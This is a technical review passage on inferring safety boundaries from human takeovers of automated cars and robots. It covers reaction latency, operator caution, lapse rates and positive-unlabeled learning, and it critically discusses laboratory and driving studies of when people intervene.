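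Another way to separate tolerance from delay is to ask the expert. Zhu and colleagues, whose single threshold cannot distinguish the two, have the expert report after each takeover how late it was. They argue that people usually know in hindsight that they were late, even if they are bad at judging exactly how late. That seems reasonable for a driver who was looking at the radio, but less convincing for differences of a few tenths of a second, in which a car at 20 m/s still travels several meters.

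### Why the true edge needs an anchor

Suppose this all works and the engineer recovers the late driver's 4 m/s² and 1 s exactly. The result is the driver's boundary, v²/8, calculated without the car's real braking rate. If the road were wet and the car could manage only 3 m/s², the true edge at 20 m/s would be 67 m from the truck instead of 25 m. A driver who hadn't noticed would still take over at exactly the same places, so no analysis of the takeover states could distinguish the two cases.

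The human's boundary can also move while the machine's limits stay the same. The braking trials were later repeated in a driving simulator. *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Task 4 Final Report*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, found that where the results differed, the simulator drivers had usually braked earlier. The gap was widest for stationary targets. The report attributes the gap to weaker visual cues in the simulator, which don't affect how well a car can brake.

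The engineer needs an anchor to get from the human's boundary to the true edge. An anchor is a further fact that ties the takeovers to what the machine can do, and the most direct kind is known dynamics. Once the engineer has measured that the brakes decelerate the car at 8 m/s², they can calculate the 25 m edge without takeover data. Subtracting that from the driver's 50 m shows how cautious the driver is. The takeovers are still useful for learning things that no instrument measures, such as how close counts as tailgating.

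The outcome of a takeover can also serve as an anchor, but successes and failures are not equally informative. A successful stop proves that its starting state was inside the safe set, because the driver found a control that worked. A crash proves that the starting state was outside the safe set only if the driver used the best control available, and many drivers brake too gently. A successful stop from 26 m and a crash under full braking from 24 m would place the edge between those distances, whatever the driver believed about the brakes. Because crashes are rare, outcomes usually limit the edge from one side only. Replays, which simulate what the automation would have done without the takeover, can supply some of the missing failures.

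An engineer with none of these can still assume that the driver is conservative. The true edge at 20 m/s could then be anywhere within 50 m of the truck. The assumption also covers only the boundary the driver has in mind. The late driver's boundary is conservative at every speed in the table, but the car still crashes at 10 m/s. Even with overconfident participants excluded, 43 of the 440 takeovers that McPherson and colleagues collected happened beyond the true edge.

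### Pooling cautious and bold operators

Most logs mix the takeovers of several people. A two-level model describes this by giving each operator a personal average and letting individual takeovers vary around it. For takeover j by operator i at a given speed,

dᵢⱼ = M + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where M is the average over all operators, uᵢ is how far operator i's average lies from M, and eᵢⱼ is the variation from one takeover to the next. The uᵢ have a standard deviation σ_B (between people) and the eᵢⱼ a standard deviation σ_W (within one person).

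If a cautious operator takes over 50 m from the truck on average at 20 m/s, and a bold one at 28 m, each with a σ_W of 5 m, their pooled average is 39 m. Neither operator usually acts at that distance, and only about 3 percent of their takeovers fall within 2 m of it. A filter that brakes at 39 m would be too late for the cautious operator, who will already have taken over in nearly 99 percent of approaches, and needlessly timid for the bold one. Although the pooled average is 14 m inside the true edge, about 27 percent of the bold operator's takeovers come dangerously late, beyond that edge.

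Collecting more takeovers from the same people doesn't help much. With k operators and n takeovers from each, the variance of the estimated average is

σ_B²/k + σ_W²/(kn),

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. If σ_B is 10 m and σ_W is 5 m, two operators with 1,000 takeovers each give a standard error of 7.1 m. Twenty operators with ten takeovers each give 2.3 m from a tenth of the data. The model is also useful for someone new. If M is 40 m and a new operator's only takeover so far came at 60 m, the best estimate of that person's average is 56 m, because the model puts 80 percent of the weight on the observation and 20 percent on everybody else.

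An engineer who must set one filter for everyone has to choose a rule for combining the operators' boundaries. The mean, 40 m in this example, leaves half of the operators with a boundary farther out than the filter's. Using the most cautious operator's boundary can let a single nervous recruit set the filter for everybody, and it makes the result depend on how many people the engineer recruited. If the operators' averages follow a bell curve, the most cautious of 10 will be at about 55 m, of 100 at about 65 m and of 1,000 at about 72 m.

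A chosen quantile is more stable. The 90th percentile of operators stays at about 53 m however many people take part, and the engineer can state that one operator in ten will still find the car too aggressive. Kiefer and colleagues reasoned similarly about when to sound a collision warning. They found that the typical driver braked hard at about the point by which 95 percent of drivers had braked when told to brake normally, so a warning there would seldom annoy people who were about to brake anyway.

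The quantile should be computed across operators, not takeovers, because cautious people take over more often. If the cautious operator above supplied nine takeovers for every one from the bold operator, their pooled average would rise from 39 m to about 48 m even though neither operator had changed. Kiefer and colleagues treated repeated trials by one driver as independent, but acknowledged that the trials probably were not. This assumption is less of a problem in an experiment, where each driver completes a planned set of trials, than it would be in a road log.

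Each of the three rules determines who is reassured, but none estimates the true edge. The bolder of the two operators is more useful for estimating it, because a successful stop from 27 m narrows down the edge far more than a hundred successful stops from 50 m.

### What silence is worth

Takeovers make up a tiny part of any log. The rest of the time, the supervisor did nothing, and how strongly that indicates approval depends on how often the supervisor was paying attention. Suppose a driver would object to 20 percent of the states of some kind, and always takes over from those when paying attention. If the driver is attentive 90 percent of the time, the absence of a takeover lowers the probability that a state was objectionable from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. If the driver is attentive half of the time, the probability falls only to 11 percent. If the driver is asleep, it stays at 20 percent.

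Even attentive people hold off on taking over for reasons other than approval. When Zhu and colleagues collected takeovers from a human expert, the expert sometimes saw the simulated agent slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. Latency also creates false approvals. At ten samples per second, the late driver's one-second delay adds about ten wrongly approved states to the log per takeover. Some learning methods therefore relabel or discard a pre-takeover window, the stretch of time just before control changes hands.

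Experimental psychologists deal with inattention by building it into the response curve. Let x measure how dangerous a state looks, and let F(x) rise from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The psychometric function, adapted to takeovers, is

P(takeover | x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x).

The guess rate, γ, is the probability of a takeover when nothing looks wrong, for example because the driver wants to turn off the road. The lapse rate, λ, is the probability that the driver fails to respond however bad things look.

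Leaving lapses out of the model can badly bias the fitted slope. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) describes an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task, but blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate λ fixed at zero, that one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve that must reach 100 percent can fit a miss on an easy trial only by rising more gradually. Letting λ vary between 0 and 6 percent brings the slope back to 1.062. In a takeover model, cutting the slope by nearly half almost doubles the estimate of σ, which moves a filter set at μ + 2σ outward. Wichmann and Hill also found in simulations that adding trials narrows the error bars but doesn't remove the bias.

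The lapse rate λ is still hard to estimate from takeovers, for two reasons. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, data contain almost no information about the lapse rate unless they include trials where the curve has nearly leveled off. For a supervised car, those trials are states of obvious danger, which are rare on the road, so an engineer would have to stage them in a simulator. Even with suitable data, Wichmann and Hill found the fitted λ to be a poor estimate of the true lapse rate, because lapses are so infrequent. This hardly matters to psychologists, who include λ only to get the threshold and slope right, but it should concern anyone who relies on the supervisor as a safeguard, since λ is the chance that the safeguard fails.

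Lapses while supervising a car can also span many consecutive samples, whereas Wichmann and Hill's model treats lapses as independent events. At ten samples per second, a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds produces 30 samples without a takeover, all from one lapse. An eye-tracking camera would help more than a better curve, because the engineer could then discard samples without a takeover that were recorded while the driver was looking away.

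Machine learning offers another way to avoid reading silence as approval. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from examples known to belong to one class and a second set that may contain either class. Here the takeovers, once cleared of turns and similar maneuvers, are the known examples of states the driver found unacceptable, and all the silent states are unlabeled. The simplest version assumes that unacceptable states receive labels at random, each with the same probability c, so that

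P(takeover | x) = c · P(unacceptable | x).

If drivers take over on 30 percent of their passes through some state, the state was unacceptable on half of those passes if c is 0.6 and on all of them if c is 0.3. The log is the same in both cases, so c has to be estimated from other information. In the psychometric function with no guessing, c is 1 − λ, so estimating it again requires measuring lapses.

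A constant c is also implausible for takeovers. Drivers watch more closely in heavy traffic than on an empty road, so they label a larger share of the bad states in traffic. A takeover usually keeps the car from going further into danger, so the labeled states cluster near the driver's boundary and are not a random sample of the states beyond it.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, reject the random-labeling assumption as often unrealistic. They start from the opposite side, treating safe demonstrations as the known examples and the states visited by a reward-seeking robot as unlabeled. A state counts as reliably forbidden if its average distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a limit set by the user. A classifier then learns the boundary between the forbidden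 and demonstrated states. With a limit of zero, nearly every state that the demonstrator never visited becomes forbidden. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the limit is tricky, but say some such parameter is generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the same demonstrations. In their obstacle-avoidance task, the right limit is roughly how far the demonstrator stayed from the real obstacle, so the user has to supply that margin in advance.

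## Laboratory studies of when people take over from robots

Driving logs rarely show whether a driver took over out of caution, after a slow reaction or because of a turn ahead. Experimenters can separate these causes by setting the machine's behavior in advance and showing every participant the same behavior. Researchers have measured where people stop a robot that is heading for an obstacle, how novices and experienced operators differ when they watch the same recording, and what a robot was doing just before people stepped in. Others have varied the robot's competence or given the supervisor a second task, and their results suggest that takeovers can change even when the danger stays the same.

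### Stopping a robot on its way to an obstacle

McPherson and colleagues ran a three-phase experiment to test their model of the supervisor as a noisy safety filter. Participants first steered a simulated robot from the keyboard for a minute to learn how sharply it could turn. In the second phase, they watched scenes in which the robot drove toward an obstacle, and chose when to intervene. Because they knew what was about to go wrong and only had to decide when to act, the second phase measured almost only each person's threshold.

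The study produced 440 takeover states. In 397 of them, or 90 percent, the robot could still have turned away in time because it was inside the true safe set, which McPherson and colleagues call the standard set. They compared this set with a generic conservative set, computed as if every obstacle were twice its real size. Only 115 takeovers happened inside the conservative set. The largest group, 282 takeovers, fell between the two boundaries, so people usually took over later than a very careful robot would have turned, but while there was still time to turn away.

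Because the experimenters left out overconfident participants, the 90 percent figure doesn't show that supervisors in general err on the safe side.

In the last phase, participants supervised teams of robots driving back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles on it. A robot had a 20 percent chance of not detecting an obstacle in its path, and the participant had to notice this and remove the obstacle before the robot hit it. Robots that detected an obstacle turned at the boundary of one of three sets: the standard set, the conservative set, or a learned set fitted to that participant's takeovers from the second phase. Each participant worked with all three. A takeover counted as unneeded if every robot near the removed obstacle had already detected it.

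Participants lost points for removing an obstacle, but half as many as for a crash. Someone playing for points should therefore remove an obstacle only if a crash is more than 50 percent likely. When a robot first approaches, the probability is only 20 percent. It rises if the robot keeps going straight, because a robot that had seen the obstacle would probably have turned by then. Suppose a participant expects three quarters of such robots to have turned by a certain point. A robot that is still going straight there has missed the obstacle with probability

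0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5,

which is exactly the point at which removing it starts to pay. The right moment to act in this phase thus depends on where the participant expects the robots to turn, as well as on how close to an obstacle feels unsafe.

### Predicted and observed unneeded takeovers

Nobody can take over from a robot in a state it never enters. Under the model, the number of unneeded takeovers for the three teams should therefore be proportional to the number of takeover states from the second phase that the robots are still free to enter.

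| Set at whose boundary the robots turn | Takeover states still open | Predicted unneeded takeovers (standard = 100) | Unneeded takeovers per trial | Observed (standard = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100 | 12.54 | 100 |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4 | 7.31 | 58.3 |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29 | 4.68 | 37.3 |

The predictions rank the teams correctly and are close in magnitude, which is impressive for a model fitted to a different task. But the match for the learned set is weaker evidence than it looks, because its figure of 220 is half of 440, and the model predicts half for any filter set at μ, whoever the participants are.

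The conservative set is a better test. For that set, the model predicts 3.6 unneeded takeovers per trial, but 4.68 occurred. One possible reason is that some takeovers don't depend on where the robot is. If about 1.5 per trial happened regardless of position, for example because a participant lost track of a robot, and the rest followed the model, the predictions would come within about 0.3 of all three averages. But adding a free parameter makes it easy to fit three numbers, so this is only a guess.

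The learned set significantly reduced unneeded takeovers compared with the standard set (p = 0.033). The conservative set did too, and the two did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports turning earlier, but not the more interesting claim that robots should turn where their particular supervisor would. The comparison with the conservative set was somewhat unfair to the learned set, because the robots turned at the level μ rather than the more cautious μ + 2σ.

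McPherson and colleagues had also hoped that fewer unneeded takeovers would make people trust the robots more, but questionnaires showed no significant increase in trust over the standard set (p = 0.21). Participants also showed no preference for the learned set over the conservative one (p = 0.8), although the learned set allowed shorter detours for nine of the eleven people analyzed. McPherson and colleagues suspect that participants cared more about being able to tell what the robots were doing than about short paths. With so few people, a modest effect on either measure could easily have gone undetected.

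### Novices and experienced operators watching the same robot

Fitting a separate boundary to each person doesn't explain why people differ. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) looked at one likely reason, experience. The researchers showed 27 people recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnel systems, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. A participant could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

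Each run contained a planned failure. The robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end or near an obstacle on a slope, or it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. The researchers started timing once the robot had been stuck at the failure point for 10 seconds. After the experiment, they used questionnaire answers to sort the participants into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators.

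Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups. The published variance figures imply a gap of very roughly a minute, which is far longer than any reaction time. Novices said they acted on plain signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, coming close to a wall or returning to places it had already covered. The recordings contained several delays before the planned failure, so novices had plenty to react to. Experienced operators more often gave the robot time to recover. One still regretted taking over, commenting that the robot would probably have recovered "if I had been more patient."

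The statistics make this result look firmer than it is. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues report 96 degrees of freedom, which is the 108 takeover times (27 people with four runs each) minus the 12 combinations of group and scenario. This treats one person's four runs as if they came from four different people. A comparison between groups of people should be based on the 27 participants, which leaves only 24 degrees of freedom.

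How much this matters depends on how consistent each person is. The reported F ratio, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, is 5.35. If the correlation between one person's runs is r, the corrected ratio is

5.35/(1 + 3r),

and with 24 degrees of freedom it must exceed 3.40 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A correlation of 0.2 is enough to bring it below that. People who tend to act early in one run probably do so in the next, so a correlation of that size would be no surprise.

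Jiang, Sikka and colleagues also say that novices' timing varied less than the other groups'. Their plot shows this pattern, but their test for unequal variances found no significant difference. The experienced group had only five operators, so its spread is hard to estimate. The study gives some reason to expect novices to act earlier, but much less reason to treat their takeovers as more consistent labels.

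The simulated continuations suggest that many early takeovers achieved little. The robot explored significantly more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators than it did by itself, but not after interventions by novices (p = 0.13). In the scenario where the robot's only mistake was choosing the wrong tunnel, it did better alone than with human help, because most people intervened before the mistake and only a few recognized it. Asking people how sure they were would not have identified the useful takeovers. Among the 19 who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

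None of the robots was in danger, and leaving one stuck against a tunnel wall for another ten seconds only meant ten seconds less exploration. The task has no true edge, so "early" means earlier than the planned failure and doesn't indicate a safety margin. Experienced operators could wait because they knew that the robot often freed itself. Similar knowledge might lead an experienced driver to leave a car in control until much closer to the true edge, where a misjudgment could cause a crash.

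### What the robot was doing before people stepped in

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked what triggers a takeover. Eight people, all of whom had operated robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded time steps. For each task, the researchers trained a separate, highly successful policy and used it to score the recordings. V*(s) is the expected reward from state s if this policy takes over, and Q*(s, a) is the expected reward if the robot first takes action a. The robot earned a reward only for finishing the task, and the reward shrank by 1 percent for each step needed to finish, so a state d steps from the finish has a value of about 0.99^d.

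If people respond to a bad action at the moment they see it, the robot's actions should score worse in takeover states than elsewhere. They hardly did. Instead, takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which V* had leveled off or fallen, and Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule:

P(takeover) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here s_t is the current state and s_{t−k} is the state k steps earlier. The best fit across all tasks and participants had k = 9, δ = −0.158 and α of about 0.6.

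Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the rule as detecting stalled progress, but the fitted threshold is negative, so a robot that stands still for nine steps, making zero progress, does not cross it. A robot 51 steps from finishing would cross it only if it were about 81 steps from finishing nine steps later. That sounds more like dropping the object than hesitating. People may well react to hesitation too, but this rule doesn't capture it.

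The researchers also tested the rule on takeovers they had not used to fit it. The rule, which looks for a setback, caught 61 percent of them, but only 17.5 percent of its alarms were right. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45 percent, with 11.4 percent of its alarms right. Random alarms, raised as often as people took over, were right 8.4 percent of the time. We calculate from these figures that takeovers were nearly four times as common after a setback as at other times.

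Four people supervised robots that learned two tasks with each of six methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated this with simulated supervisors. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking of all six methods as the people did, while the alternatives agreed less well. A random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. This is good evidence that the rule is useful for choosing between learning methods, as its designers intended, but weaker evidence about when people take over, because a simulated supervisor can step in at the wrong moments and still favor the same methods.

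According to the appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behavior to be "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress." If this wording came from their instructions, the main finding partly reflects those instructions. The tasks also gave participants little to worry about except progress, since the simulated arm could not hurt anyone.

If people watching a car reacted in the same way, their takeover states would have to be interpreted differently. In McPherson and colleagues' model, the supervisor acts when safety reaches a certain level, so the takeover state shows where that level is. If the supervisor reacts to a change in safety instead, the takeover state shows that safety was getting worse. A car moving at 20 m/s toward a stopped truck loses 10 m of safety value every half second, whether the truck is 200 m or 40 m away. Someone who reacts to that loss could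 take over at either distance, and the recorded distance would mostly show when they started paying attention. The experiment can't settle how much this happens on the road, but it gives a reason to measure why people take over before fitting a boundary to their takeover states.

In the same data, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30 percent of takeovers, the arm ended up further from finishing the task than when the person took control. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume in their model that people take over when they expect to do better than the robot. That may be true of these participants, but their expectation was often wrong. This is another reason not to treat a failed rescue as proof that recovery was already impossible when trying to locate the true boundary of the safe set.

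### A more competent robot gets corrected sooner

A supervisor's threshold may also depend on what the robot did earlier. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a real robot arm place colored blocks in matching holes. Participants could push the arm to a different place at any time. The robot planned to place 75 percent of its 64 blocks correctly for half of the participants, and 25 percent for the other half. Its motion was either direct, legible (exaggerated so that the target became obvious early), or deliberately misleading.

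Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone for longer. They found the opposite.

| | Robot plans 25% correctly | Robot plans 75% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of path left at correction, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Share of path left at correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

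When the robots' motion was direct or legible, people stopped the competent robot earlier than the poor one. They also corrected more of its good placements and let fewer of its bad ones through. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

Workload could also explain much of this. Someone supervising the poor robot had to correct 48 of the 64 blocks by hand, compared with 16 for the good one. A person who expects to correct so many blocks may let the arm carry each one most of the way and then nudge it the last few centimeters. They may also get tired or bored and miss some corrections. Because the robot's record and the workload changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

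The timing results have the same statistical weakness as the tunnel study, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysis treats almost 2,000 corrections by 60 people as independent. The rates of missed and unneeded corrections are statistically sounder because each participant contributes one number to them.

Those rates also show that the absence of a correction is much better evidence of success with some robots than with others. On average, a participant with the poor robot left alone about 5 of its 48 planned failures and nearly all of its 16 planned successes, so about a quarter of the blocks left alone were failures. With the good robot, the figure was about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1 and 7.1 percent, and advise against reading the absence of a correction as approval when the robot is highly competent. But those percentages are incompatible with their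 own rates of missed corrections, which support the opposite advice.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald later analyzed corrections from the same setup and found that only 6.5 percent came before the arm had covered 70 percent of its path. A misplaced block did no harm until the robot let go of it, so participants could watch almost to the end and still fix the mistake. For corrections made in the first 90 percent of the path, they also found that leaving the arm's distance from its goal out of a model improved the model's predictions. This suggests that people who stepped in before the very end paid more attention to how the arm was moving than to how far it had left to go.

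If drivers become stricter with a better system, a new version of the software could lead to earlier takeovers even though the true boundary of its safe set has not moved. Safety labels collected with the old version would then describe a boundary that drivers no longer use.

### Trust and a second task

Supervisors often have other work to do. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) reports an experiment in which 11 students supervised a simulated robot on one screen while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball on another. The robot fetched groceries from shelves. It succeeded in 96 percent of easy retrievals and 75 percent of hard ones, where an obstacle blocked its direct path. The students rated their trust in the robot after each of 60 retrievals.

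They interrupted the robot at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study by the same group without the ball. The comparison is between two separate studies, so the second task may not be the only cause. Within the newer study, Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a formula for the probability of an interruption during a hard retrieval:

P(interrupt) = 1/(1 + exp(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)).

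T is trust and G is engagement with the ball, estimated from how well the participant tracked it in the previous trial. Both run from about 0 to 10. With typical values of 7 for trust and 9 for engagement, the probability is 9 percent. If trust drops to 3, the probability doubles to 18 percent. If trust stays at 7 but engagement drops to 4, the probability rises to 43 percent. During an easy retrieval, the corresponding formula never gives more than 3 percent.

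The robot's chance of success in a hard retrieval is 75 percent in all of these cases, so the formula describes the supervisor's state of mind, not the danger. Under the points system, interrupting was worthwhile only if the participant put the chance of success below 57 percent, so participants had no reason to interrupt unless they saw some sign of trouble.

Cause and effect are hard to separate, though. Interrupting the robot always ruined the tracking score, so a low engagement value may just mean that the participant interrupted on the previous trial, and people who interrupt once may be inclined to do it again. Trust ratings averaged 7.4 after a success, 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after an interruption. People with little trust interrupt more often, so these averages don't show that interrupting lowers trust.

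Trust and workload also do not always change together. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked images of objects it had found. Each person completed one session without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with alerts from a learned policy. The fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy triggered one when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that a human could help.

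On a standard questionnaire, workload fell from 51.5 without alerts to 43.8 with the fixed rule and 39.5 with the learned policy. The area the robot explored rose from 569 to 596 to 678 square meters across the same conditions. Trust did not change significantly. Alerts evidently helped people divide their attention without changing their opinion of the robot, so a trust questionnaire would be a poor substitute for measuring where they looked.

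Participants said that they stepped in when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already covered. Novices in the tunnel study mentioned nearly the same cues, which fit the idea that people watch for a lack of progress. But the fixed rule triggers alerts based on the same cues. If a person intervenes because of an alert, the recorded state reflects the 12 seconds and 4 cm that the designers chose, plus the person's response time. An engineer would need to separate these interventions from those that people started on their own, because only the latter count as takeovers for the purpose of finding a human's boundary.

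None of these experiments changed what the robot could physically do while keeping everything the supervisor saw the same. McPherson and colleagues could have done this by halving the robot's turning rate for some participants after the practice minute. If those participants still took over in the same places, their takeovers would reflect their beliefs about the robot, not its new limits. If they gradually took over farther out as they watched the robot struggle to turn, the size and speed of the shift would show how much a takeover state can reveal about the true boundary of the safe set.

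## Driver studies of reaction time, comfort and voluntary takeovers

Researchers have timed takeovers in cars far more often than in other machines, and some have asked drivers why they intervened. Their results show roughly how far latency and discomfort shift the state in which a driver takes over, and how many takeovers are unrelated to danger. At ordinary road speeds, the distance a car travels during the driver's latency can be as long as its braking distance.

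### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments that had a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the interval between a prompt, either an alarm or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average takeover times had a mean of 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

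A car at 20 m/s travels 54 m in 2.72 s, more than twice the 25 m it needs to stop. If a driver meant to act 50 m from the stopped truck but took that long to brake, the car would hit the truck before the driver touched the brake.

Drivers in real cars seem to be quicker. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 23 m in that time, so the same driver would take over 27 m from the truck and just manage to stop. Liang and colleagues present the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators. Alertness may also explain part of it, because the manufacturers' drivers were presumably watching the road, whereas participants had another task in 377 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analyzed.

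The averages also don't show how long slow drivers take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task and little traffic around them averaged 2.58 s, with a standard deviation of 0.97 s. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. If these follow a log-normal curve, one driver in 20 would need more than 4.4 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 88 m. Even this estimate may be too low, since the published averages leave out drivers who never responded.

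Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments to find out what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Alarm instead of no alarm | −0.58 s |
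| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alarm instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible alarms come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, although older people usually have slower reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control. A driver who takes over in 3 s may therefore have been able to act sooner, so the full 3 s shouldn't be treated as latency.

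### Responding to an alarm

The state recorded after a car's alarm depends heavily on when the system raised the alarm, as with the alerts from the four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 experiments that gives average takeover times for four common warning times. The last two columns of the table assume that the car holds 20 m/s and would reach the stopped truck when the warning time runs out.

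| Warning time (s) | Average takeover time (s) | Time left at takeover (s) | Distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 | 37 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 39 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 66 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 | 79 |

The truck and the brakes are the same in every row, but the takeover state varies by 42 m. A boundary fitted to these states would mostly reflect the designers' choice of warning time.

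The meta-analysis covers responses to alarms and staged events, not voluntary takeovers. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments with more than one prompt, such as one in which drivers could see the obstacle 3 s before the alarm, because nobody could tell which prompt the drivers were responding to. Their closest data to voluntary takeovers come from 34 conditions without an alarm, in which response times averaged 2.40 s. These times were measured from the start of the event, so they include any time a driver spent watching, for example, a car ahead slow down before deciding that it mattered. Latency excludes that time, so it is probably a good deal shorter for a driver who is already watching the road.

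Time pressure can also change what the driver decides. In simulator experiments reported in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), an automated system suggested actions such as avoiding another car. When drivers had more than 3.5 s to decide, their choices came close to the best ones, as judged by gains and losses that other people had rated in a questionnaire. With less time, they tended to choose simple, cautious actions whatever the system suggested. Some late takeovers may therefore be default reactions, which are weak evidence of where the driver would place the boundary of the safe set given time to think.

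### Where following becomes uncomfortable

Experiments on discomfort often use time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the following car's speed. A gap of 40 m at 20 m/s is a headway of 2 s. In three simulator experiments, Siebert tested headways from 0.5 to 4 s at 50, 100 and 150 km/h, and concluded that drivers' subjective experience has a threshold. Siebert, Oehl and Pfister followed up an earlier experiment in which ratings of risk, difficulty and effort stayed at or near zero at long headways and began to rise noticeably at around 2 s.

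Researchers have disagreed about whether these feelings rise steadily as the gap shrinks or only after a threshold. If discomfort rose steadily, it would have no natural starting point, and when a driver took over would depend more on how much discomfort they would tolerate.

The table compares a 2 s headway with the gap a driver needs in two emergencies, assuming the following car brakes at 8 m/s². In the first, the car ahead also brakes at 8 m/s² and the following driver brakes 1 s later. In the second, the car ahead stops instantly, for example by hitting a stationary truck, and the following car brakes at once.

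| Speed (km/h) | Gap at 2 s headway (m) | Needed if the car ahead brakes (m) | Needed if the car ahead stops dead (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| 100 | 56 | 28 | 48 |
| 150 | 83 | 42 | 109 |

When the car ahead brakes, a 2 s headway gives the driver twice the necessary room at every speed. When the car ahead stops instantly, the same headway is generous at 50 km/h, leaves about a quarter of a second to react at 100 km/h, and is about 25 m too short at 150 km/h. Headway experiments have found that comfort thresholds vary between people but do not differ significantly between speeds for the same person. If so, no fixed correction in seconds or meters will convert even one driver's comfort threshold into the true boundary of the safe set.

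Discomfort doesn't always make people act. In measurements of American interstate traffic published in 1970, nearly half of all headways were between 1 and 2 s, and more than a fifth were below 1 s. Drivers in a hurry accept even shorter gaps. The headway at which someone takes over could therefore be well below the one at which they start to feel uneasy.

### Why commuters intervened

Mulhall, Lenné and colleagues sorted hundreds of takeovers from Cadillac's and Tesla's assistance systems by the car's motion and found groups such as braking, accelerating and evasive maneuvers. However, we can infer only part of the driver's motive from motion alone.

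*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* studied Porsche employees who drove a company car to and from work for a week, using a system that controlled only the car's speed. The system followed speed limits, slowed for bends and kept its distance from the car ahead, but it did not respond to traffic lights or crossing traffic. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a voice note saying what they had done and why. The 17 drivers with usable data covered 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes.

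With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 percent of interventions reflected personal preference in situations that the system could handle. Another 27.7 percent were mandatory because the system was not designed for the situation, and most of those involved giving way or stopping at red lights. Wrong information, such as a misread speed limit, accounted for 12.3 percent. In only about 3 percent had the system failed to detect a vehicle ahead, the case most like the truck example. Just 45 interventions adjusted how the system followed another car, most often because the driver wanted to close the gap. Drivers could also choose their preferred headway in the settings, and those changes were not counted as interventions.

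Schwager's doctoral thesis, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (2026), analyzed the same drives in more detail. In 86 percent of the preference interventions, the driver pressed the accelerator or raised the set speed. If an engineer labeled all these states as unsafe, a safety filter trained on those labels would classify slow driving as unsafe. About 27 percent of all interventions were changes to the set speed, which left the system in control and so were not strictly takeovers.

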